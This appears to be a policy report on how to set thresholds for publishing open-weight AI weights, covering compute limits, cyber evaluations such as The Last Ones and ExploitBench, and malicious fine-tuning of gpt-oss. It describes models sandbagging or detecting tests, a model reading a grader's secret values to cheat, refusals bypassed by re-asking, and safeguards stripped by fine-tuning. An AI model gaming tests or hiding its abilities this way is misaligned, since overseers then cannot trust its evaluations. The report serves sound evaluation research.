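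BIS also tied the threshold to the most powerful open model. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as that open one. For example, if matching the open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10²⁶. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and the Department of Energy would compare models using common benchmarks. The reasoning was that there is little reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free. However, each powerful open release could loosen the controls on closed models, and the formula could not lower the threshold below 10²⁶.

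Companies that built on open models could add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training, or a quarter of the moving threshold if that was higher, without bringing the resulting model under the control. BIS called this a relatively small amount, though 2 × 10²⁵ operations is more than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The AGORA database of AI policy documents lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The federal review that began in 2026 selects models by their results on classified cyber tests rather than by training compute.

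### How well compute predicts ability

BIS's claim about a fixed design is well supported. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They fitted the equation

C = k × ln F + b

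where C is ability, F is training compute, k is how much ability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average value of k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points (0.168 × ln 10). For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The relationship is much looser across different designs. Developers now train models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks such as coding. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compares several OpenAI models on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower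 score, 137 against 149. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives these figures.

A compute threshold can include the operations used for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but it counts every operation equally, and an operation in one stage may add far more ability than an operation in the other. The balance between the two stages has changed since regulators chose their thresholds. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

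Compute is also a poor guide to the risk from specialised models. Some biological design tools are small, which is presumably why Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences.

### The drift of a fixed line

Even if compute predicted ability perfectly on the day a rule took effect, the prediction would go out of date because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. In the equation above, b rises, so a smaller F gives the same C. Ho and colleagues estimated that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, which implies that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

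At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The compute needed will drop below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama family the value of k comes from.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
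| Llama | 5× | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Average of the three families | 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The full range runs from 1×, at which there would be no drift, to 50×, at which the EU's threshold would be out of date within eight months. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, but did not have the data to test this.

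Other evidence also suggests that the drift is large. On the same scale, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from July 2024, scored slightly higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023. More recently, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably less, and public estimates had typically been too high. These models would have fallen below both American thresholds. Another developer that matched them with similar efficiency could publish the weights without crossing a 10²⁶ threshold.

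*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the threshold would catch some of the strongest models and miss others that were at the frontier when they came out.

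A regulator could lower its threshold every year, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ FLOP figure as technology improves. To match a sixfold annual gain in training efficiency, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. It would then be close to the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, and the systemic-risk rules would apply to many developers with modest budgets.

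### Distillation and computation after training

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the student 2 × 10²⁴. The student's own compute is well below the EU's threshold, but the total including the teacher's is far above it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the teacher's compute could distort the result.

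The Commission's guidelines count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. BIS's definition had no such provision, and it excluded the preparation of training data, so it may have left out the original model's compute. Counting that compute makes sense when one company trains both models. The rule is much harder to enforce when a company distils a competitor's model through an API, because the company will not know how much compute the original model took and may not admit to using that model.

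People can also get more out of a model by using more computation when they run it, either to let it reason for longer or to make many attempts at the same problem. Suppose a published model has 100 billion parameters and a 0.2% chance of completing a certain network break-in. Each attempt takes a million tokens, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the attempts are independent, a thousand of them give an 86% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). Together they use 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is one fifty-thousandth of the EU's threshold and does not count towards it. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot limit the number of attempts as it could on a hosted service.

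### Compute as a filter for testing

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept these criticisms and still argue for using the thresholds to select models for testing. A regulator cannot test every model that someone uploads, and compute is an easy way to narrow them down. The test results would then determine whether the developer may publish the weights. The EU's rule already works partly in this way, since its presumption starts an assessment that can confirm or overturn it.

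Compute is much better suited to filtering which models need testing, because a filter does not need to measure danger precisely. Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, since the weights may be released untested and cannot be recalled, while a false alarm makes the developer pay for unnecessary tests. That is a reason to set the threshold low and keep lowering it, but doing so becomes expensive for small developers. Suppose a full set of tests costs $500,000 and training a model at 10²⁵ FLOP costs $20 million, so testing adds 2.5%. If the cost of training an equally capable model fell sixfold each year, it would be about $560,000 after two years, and the same tests would nearly double the bill.

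Pretraining loss might make a better filter than compute because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it with other measurements to set common limits on how far they advance. Kaplan agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A developer could also change its training so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model. A limit on loss alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Kaplan suggested also tracking overall ability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much the model speeds up AI research.

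Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing the pace of AI development, but a developer eager to release a model openly would have the same incentive to manipulate its loss. Compute is harder to disguise because chips and electricity leave records. A regulator could use compute to get early notice of large models. It could also run a few inexpensive tests on smaller models before release and send any that did unexpectedly well for a full evaluation.

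## Test scores as a threshold

Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to judge its danger than counting the operations used to train it. A standards body could base a release threshold on question sets, agent tasks, cyber ranges or uplift trials with people. These tests differ in cost and in how closely they resemble a real attack.

### Four kinds of test

A question set is a list of written problems with known answers. It measures knowledge and reasoning, but answering questions about network security is still far from breaking into a network. Question sets also do little to distinguish recent models. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking included several other models for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general and professional knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8% and the older DeepSeek R1 scored 87.5%. On Cybench, a set of hacking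 exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and R1 scored 16.7%.

In an agent task, the model gets tools such as a command line and works towards a goal over many steps. Many cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a program or website to find hidden text. UK AISI grades its tasks by who could complete them, from a data analyst who knows little about security to an expert with more than ten years in the field. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. According to UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model from April 2026, succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. Each task covers only one skill, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps on several machines.

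A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out the whole sequence of steps in an attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model is given initial access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

An uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model, comes closest to measuring whether a model would help a criminal. But these trials are slow, and their results can be out of date before publication. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the research institute RAND in which people attempted capture-the-flag exercises with chatbots from August 2025. Participants had up to eight hours, and the researchers found no statistically significant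 uplift.

They then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act as agents, using models available in April 2026. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it needed no knowledge of hacking and mostly dealt with stalled processes. A threshold based on the trial would have cleared the chatbots, perhaps correctly, but the trial provided very little information about the agents released a few months later.

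### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model jointly and published their results on 23 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because of how the model was hosted at the time. The two main tests were ExploitBench (a set of agent tasks) and The Last Ones.

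*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses agent tasks based on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 "flags". The easiest are for running the faulty lines of code and crashing the program. Harder ones are for reading and writing memory that should be out of reach. The hardest is for arbitrary code execution, making the program run whatever instructions the attacker chooses.

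CAISI's score is the percentage of available flags a model captures across all 41 flaws, so a model can score points without taking over any target. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests, scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 earned its points on the lower and middle parts of the ladder and achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20.

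Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The other nine runs averaged about 15 steps. The most capable closed models had completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete run that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

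The institutes did not name a score at which Moonshot should withhold the weights. The test results alone could not have determined whether it should, as some hypothetical rules show.

| Invented rule: withhold the weights if the model... | Kimi K3's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench flaw | 0 of 41 | Publish |
| Captures at least a quarter of the ExploitBench flags | 32% | Withhold |
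| Completes half the steps of The Last Ones on average | 17 of 32 | Withhold |
| Completes The Last Ones at least once in ten runs | 1 | Withhold |
| Completes The Last Ones at least five times in ten runs | 1 | Publish |

All five rules sound reasonable, and someone who already knew the results could pick the one that gave the answer they wanted. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had planned to run its standard cyber tests on the model once the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the release.

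CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking came even later in the process. Moonshot published the model on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation in December. The model scored 40% on Cybench and 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, while GPT-5 scored 73.5% and 65.6%. CAISI again ranked the model against others without saying what score would be too high.

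The two Kimi reports have no cyber test in common. By July 2026, CAISI listed Cybench and CVE-Bench as "historical" benchmarks, and the Kimi K3 assessment gave no scores on either. If the government had set a threshold of 60% on Cybench in November 2025, within eight months it would have needed a way to convert that threshold to a score on newer tests.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI has a method that could help with this translation. It puts models and tasks on a common scale using item response theory, a technique that exam boards use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each model gets a number for its ability and each task gets a number for its difficulty. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and its odds improve as the gap in its favour grows:

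odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A gain of 400 points therefore multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, so its success rate is 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%. The same gain raises a 1% success rate to about 9%, and a 90% rate to about 99%. The increase in percentage points is largest for tasks of middling difficulty.

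CAISI (2026) used the scale to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that scored 800. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 78% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving. Both scores had a small margin of error of 28 points. A model whose true ability was 28 points above its score would solve about 54% of the tasks that its score predicts it has a 50% chance of solving.

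A regulator could use the scale to set a threshold that still applies when the tests change. It might choose a task that it does not want open-weight models to complete reliably, such as a particular network attack, and set the threshold at that task's difficulty. Any model above the threshold would have a better than even chance of completing the task, whichever tests evaluators had used to measure the model. CAISI refits the scale as tests and models change, so the scale would need some fixed tasks to keep it from shifting.

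The method also wrongly assumes that ability is a single quantity, so that a model that is better at one task is better at all of them. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks by 70.5% to 65.6%. A combined cyber score would not show that Mythos Preview is the more dangerous of the two at building browser exploits.

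The problem is worse for scores that cover several subjects. DeepSeek's score of 800 weights five subjects equally, including mathematics, so a model that excelled at hacking but was mediocre at everything else could have an unremarkable score. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber, which would suit a threshold better. For Kimi K3, however, the cyber estimate came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than the others.

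### Chance results near a cut-off

Kimi K3 took over the network in one of ten runs, but its true success rate could be far from 10%. The usual 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. A model that succeeds only 0.3% of the time has about a 3% chance of completing at least one run in ten, and a model that succeeds 44% of the time has about a 3% chance of completing no more than one.

This makes a cut-off hard to place. Suppose a rule says that a developer must withhold the weights of any model that succeeds in at least one of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% would do so about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the decision about its weights would depend largely on chance. The table shows how often models of different ability would meet this threshold and two others.

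| True success rate | At least 1 in 10 runs | At least 3 in 10 runs | At least 10 in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 55% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% | Over 99% |

Requiring three completed runs makes a weak model less likely to cross the threshold by luck, but a model with a 20% success rate would still fall short about two times in three. With 100 runs, the rule almost perfectly separates models with a 5% success rate from those with a 20% rate. Chance would still largely determine the result only for models with rates very close to 10%.

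GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs in one UK AISI evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI later reported three in ten. A rule against releasing the weights of any model that completed three or more of ten runs would have allowed GPT-5.5's release after the first result but not the second, even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

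Developers can also exploit repeat tests. If a company can ask for a new round of ten runs whenever it dislikes the result, a model that succeeds in 5% of runs has about a 94% chance of completing at least one of three rounds without a success. A rule would have to fix the number of rounds in advance and count all the runs.

Ten runs seems too few for a decision that cannot be undone, and extra runs are affordable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that one full-length run of The Last Ones cost roughly $85 for the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. A hundred runs would cost between about $4,600 and $8,500. If a model completed 10 of them, the 95% interval would shrink to between about 5% and 18%.

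### More runs or more tasks

Repeated runs on one network show only how well a model attacks that network. A model that takes over The Last Ones 10% of the time might do far better or worse on a network with different weaknesses. UK AISI therefore treats comparisons based on its few ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its many narrow tasks.

NIST's publication AI 800-3, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar questions in general. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, explains that evaluators often report one figure without saying which of the two they mean. The margin of error is wider for accuracy in general because the evaluators might have picked unusually easy or hard questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed test but not in general.

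Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws in the test. If those flaws were a random sample of similar ones, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. An attacker who used the model on 100 such flaws might then succeed with several of them.

NIST recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions. It also demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST applied this method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, it gave narrower margins of error than the usual averages, though it relies on more assumptions about the data.

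The method can also show whether a model with a middling score always solves some tasks and never solves others, or solves every task some of the time. Averages hide this difference, which matters for open weights because people who download them can make as many attempts as they can pay for. Two models might each complete 10 of 20 break-ins on a single attempt, one because it always completes the same 10 and the other because it has a 50% chance at each. Given five attempts at every break-in, the first would still complete 10, but the second would complete about 19 and so would be more dangerous to publish.

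### Token limits and other conditions

Evaluators usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens, so a low score may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examines whether models in UK AISI's cyber tests had stopped improving when they reached the limit. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving. On The Last Ones, a multi-step test with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. Of the other two, the oldest seemed to be stuck, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

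McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gain more from a large budget. A limit that seemed generous one year may therefore understate what the next year's models can do, and by a growing amount. The researchers advise evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets. UK AISI has run into the same problem when estimating how long a cyber task models can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, success rates would have been too high for a reliable estimate without a budget limit.

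For open-weight models, a budget in dollars might be more useful than one in tokens. UK AISI estimated that a full run of The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly on this range, so the extra attempts might not have helped. But a cheap model with a 5% success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 independent attempts.

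A model's score also depends on the instructions it receives during a run. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley tried sending models reminders, for instance to keep going when they stopped early. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control over the engine's memory on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 8, down from 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution on one flaw, but only when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. A rule that prescribed one set-up for every model would therefore underestimate some of them, but letting each developer choose would invite it to pick the set-up with the lowest score.

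The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. On 8 July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had captured 21.4% of the ExploitBench flags, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the later assessment does not explain it. With a cut-off of 23%, GLM-5.2 would have been below the threshold in the first government report and above it in the second.

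### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones was deliberately built with a route to the end, and nobody monitors its network, so a model can trigger any number of security alerts without penalty. On a real network, a failed attempt may lead defenders to remove the attacker.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker's model succeeds on 10% of attempts. On an undefended network, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But if each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is at most about 18%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

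A test on an undefended range therefore exaggerates the danger to a well-run bank. It more accurately reflects the danger to a small firm or a hospital with old equipment, which may also have no one watching for attacks. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations should now include active defenders, because models have become so good at attacking passive targets that those tests reveal little. They also point out that attack-only tests leave out the help AI may be giving defenders.

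*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares ranges with and without an active opponent. An AI attacker took over both simulated organisations when nobody resisted, so a test without defenders could not have shown how much stronger the next attacker was. Adding defenders makes a threshold harder to apply, though, because the score then depends on their skill, and a model might fall below the cut-off because it faced a good team. A standards body would have to specify the defenders as carefully as the network, most likely by using software that behaves the same way each time.

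UK AISI has since built ranges with stronger security measures. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's next open-weight model did about as well on three of these ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot had published the weights in November, so this evidence also came too late to affect the release.

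### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Mythos Preview 99.5% and GPT-5.5 100%. Hacking tests are becoming saturated too. At first no model could complete the hacking test The Last Ones, but by July 2026 four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had completed it.

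Evaluators can still use a saturated test to clear weak models with little effort. But the test cannot show whether a strong model is just above the cut-off or far above it, and a regulator may want to respond differently in each case.

Tests can also leak into training data, especially if they are public. The ExploitBench code is open source, and Lee and Brumley published the transcripts of the public models' runs. This lets other researchers check the results, but future models could also be trained on the code and transcripts.

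Private tests can show how far public scores mislead. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro roughly matched models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not published, they scored 44% and 60%. Leaked test questions may explain part of the difference, but DeepSeek may also have chosen tests that suited its model. To avoid such selection, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

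In July 2026, NIST launched a wider testing programme that uses hidden data (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). It begins with models that interpret images, so it does not yet cover hacking. Hiding the questions is also not enough if the model can reach the answers during the test. Lee and Brumley found and blocked two forms of cheating in early versions of ExploitBench, one of which involved reading the grader's secret values from the disk.

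### Low scores on purpose

Developers normally want high scores, because customers compare them. A release threshold gives any company that wants to publish its weights a reason to want low scores instead. Deliberate underperformance therefore becomes a greater worry for the regulator, while leaked test questions matter less because they make a model look more dangerous than it is.

A developer could train a model to fail at tasks that look like the official test but still carry out similar attacks elsewhere. A model might also detect a test and underperform without anyone intending it. Either would produce the same scores as a real lack of ability. Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious cyber questions but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, and the evaluators got past this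 by asking again.

Developers can also lower a score honestly, by making the model worse at attacks. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to keep its general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a rough threshold for release, but Moonshot didn't specify a test or score. UK AISI's December result is compatible with that aim, since Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model by then. The result also suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept a great deal of hacking ability despite the removal.

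Evaluators have some ways to tell a weak model from one that scores below its ability. They can use private tasks that the developer has not seen, and look for inconsistent results, such as finding and fixing difficult bugs but failing to exploit simple ones. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether the missing ability returns.

### NIST's advice on running benchmarks

NIST's draft guideline on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers many of the choices that changed the scores above. CAISI published it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Its sections cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and recommends them particularly when time, expertise or money is short,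 as is the case for most decisions made in the days before a launch.

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers drew NIST's attention to their work on the reliability of AI agents. An unreliable agent makes poor office software, but unreliability is much less of an obstacle for an attacker who can easily retry, as in the example of the erratic model.

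Neither AI 800-2 nor AI 800-3 is a guide to choosing a cut-off. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government testing bodies, similarly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It also excludes red-teaming and refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on testing agents.

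## What the weights could be made to do after release

Most published test scores describe a model as its developer supplies it. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the model, so these scores may understate what a malicious user could make it do. Several groups of researchers therefore argue that evaluators should judge an open model by the most dangerous version people could realistically make of it.

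The argument's premises are that people can remove a model's safeguards, give it new abilities, and pass altered copies to others who could not have made them.

### Altered models in circulation

Plenty of evidence shows that people can remove safeguards. Someone running a model on their own machine can leave out any separate filter the developer supplied. Removing refusals takes more work because they are part of the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to remove them. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work onerous.

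Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai wrote the framework together.

People also adapt models to new harmful purposes. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence is weaker for weapons and hacking, which may require skills that are hard to teach a model.

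Altered copies spread easily because people share them on the same platforms as the originals. Hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release in August 2025, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* People can use these copies without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies that build products on an open model also inherit its flaws.

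### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open models had typically reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which gives little information about how an altered copy would behave.

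The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a model of similar quality from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. The resulting model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

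They then made two specialised versions of the model. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept a harder, professional set for the final test.

In both fields they compared the results with those of o3, a closed model. OpenAI had judged it to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In biology they also made comparisons with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which come from a slightly different version of the model.

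| Test | What it covers | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biology questions | Five stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that is obscure outside the field | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert (42%) |
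| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Difficult hacking exercises | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Five cyber ranges | Whole attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints |

On the long-form questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline. This result is the best argument for testing fine-tuned versions, because an evaluator who tested only the released model would have recorded no danger.

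Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with much less than a million dollars might have achieved a good part of it.

Fine-tuning improved hacking much less. Scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and none of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. The model failed mostly because it lacked general skills as an agent, such as judging time limits and persisting with promising approaches. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be feasible on an attacker's own machines but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

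On the biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but not by much. In four further tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser and roughly level with o3. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst and probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead.

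OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model. They judged that it might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. Özcan and colleagues still objected that OpenAI had judged the model against a "moving target", under its own framework and without external oversight. The outside review only partly answers this objection, because the reviewers could improve the tests but OpenAI set the capability level and made the decision.

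### A comparison that has aged

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now far behind. In the summer of 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five simulated networks unaided. Within a year, the open-weight Kimi K3 had taken over UK AISI's network The Last Ones. The networks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but models have clearly improved. A report today that a developer's fine-tuned model was stronger than o3 would surprise almost nobody and would not help anyone decide whether to publish the weights.

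The finding that fine-tuning adds little to hacking ability may not hold either. Since gpt-oss failed mainly because it was poor at agentic tasks, a more competent model might gain a lot from specialised training, or it might already have learned most of what the training could teach.

Only new tests could settle this, and developers have published very few. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported fine-tuning tests before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. For most open models, then, the public scores are a lower bound on what someone could make the weights do.

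Government institutes can't easily fill this gap from outside, because to fine-tune a model before its release they need either the weights or a service that lets them train it. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states. A release rule that required malicious fine-tuning tests would also have to require access for the testers.

### Tamper resistance as a metric

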